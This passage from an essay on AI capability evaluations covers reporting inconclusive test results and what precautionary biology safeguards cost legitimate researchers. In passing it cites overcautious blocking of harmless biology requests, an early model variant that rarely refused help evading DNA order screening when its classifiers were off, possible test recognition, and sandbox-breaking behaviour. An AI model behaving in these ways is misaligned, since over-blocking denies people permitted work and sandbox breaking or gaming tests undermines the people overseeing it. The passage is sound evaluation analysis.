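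A result can also change a great deal depending on whether each prompt or each response counts as a trial, and Kaur points out that users receive responses, not prompts. In the Claude 2 data discussed earlier, the four flagged prompts could account for 4 to 20 harmful responses. If no other prompt produced any, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

Kaur also asks evaluators to publish the prior odds and the relative seriousness of each type of error that they used to set their threshold, and to state the strongest claim the test supports. If a capability is too rare for any affordable test to detect, the report should name the other evidence the decision relied on. She recommends registering the decision criteria before the test, which would also answer the question about CB-2.

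For the inconclusive result in the running example, a useful report might read: "The model solved 2 of 12 items in one attempt each, and an expert confirmed both. The 95% interval is 2% to 48%, which includes our 25% threshold. The same procedure detected capability C in 8 of 10 models known to have it. We are adding safeguards because we have not ruled out the capability." A reader who prefers the first rule could disagree with that decision without guessing at the evidence.

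### What precaution costs

Safeguards on a model that may be dangerous also block people with legitimate work. Claude Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. When Anthropic released it, the company said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate could be much higher for biologists. Two months later, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

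Biologists still face substantial limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Claude Opus 5, even though biology blocks fell by about 40% from the previous version. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts, including harmless ones. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. Developers should measure how often models fail to answer harmless prompts as carefully as they measure harmful answers, and Anthropic now recommends testing for both, according to Business Standard.

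However, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. This is evidence that people with relevant training may seek such help, so the threat is not purely hypothetical, but it doesn't show how much Claude could have helped them.

A cautious classification helps only if the safeguards work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that, with its external classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all such requests. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout, so the external classifiers were working.

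Constant precaution can also make a threshold meaningless. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High even though scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. The classification may well be correct, since a small fall could be noise or a sign that the model recognised the test. But if no plausible score would lead OpenAI to remove the label, the label no longer helps anyone tell models apart. Developers could avoid this by stating in advance what evidence would reverse the presumption that a model is High, including how many test items and positive controls they would need.

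For catastrophic misuse, taking precautions unless the capability is ruled out still seems the better default, provided the developer can keep the safeguards narrow and adjust them later. Verified access makes this easier. Researchers whose work is impeded by the safeguards can apply for access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026). OpenAI offers Rosalind only to organisations it approves. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot rely on such safeguards, because anyone can remove them and nobody can recall the model. For that developer, precaution means withholding the weights until tests are good enough to rule out the capability, which may never happen for a very rare skill.
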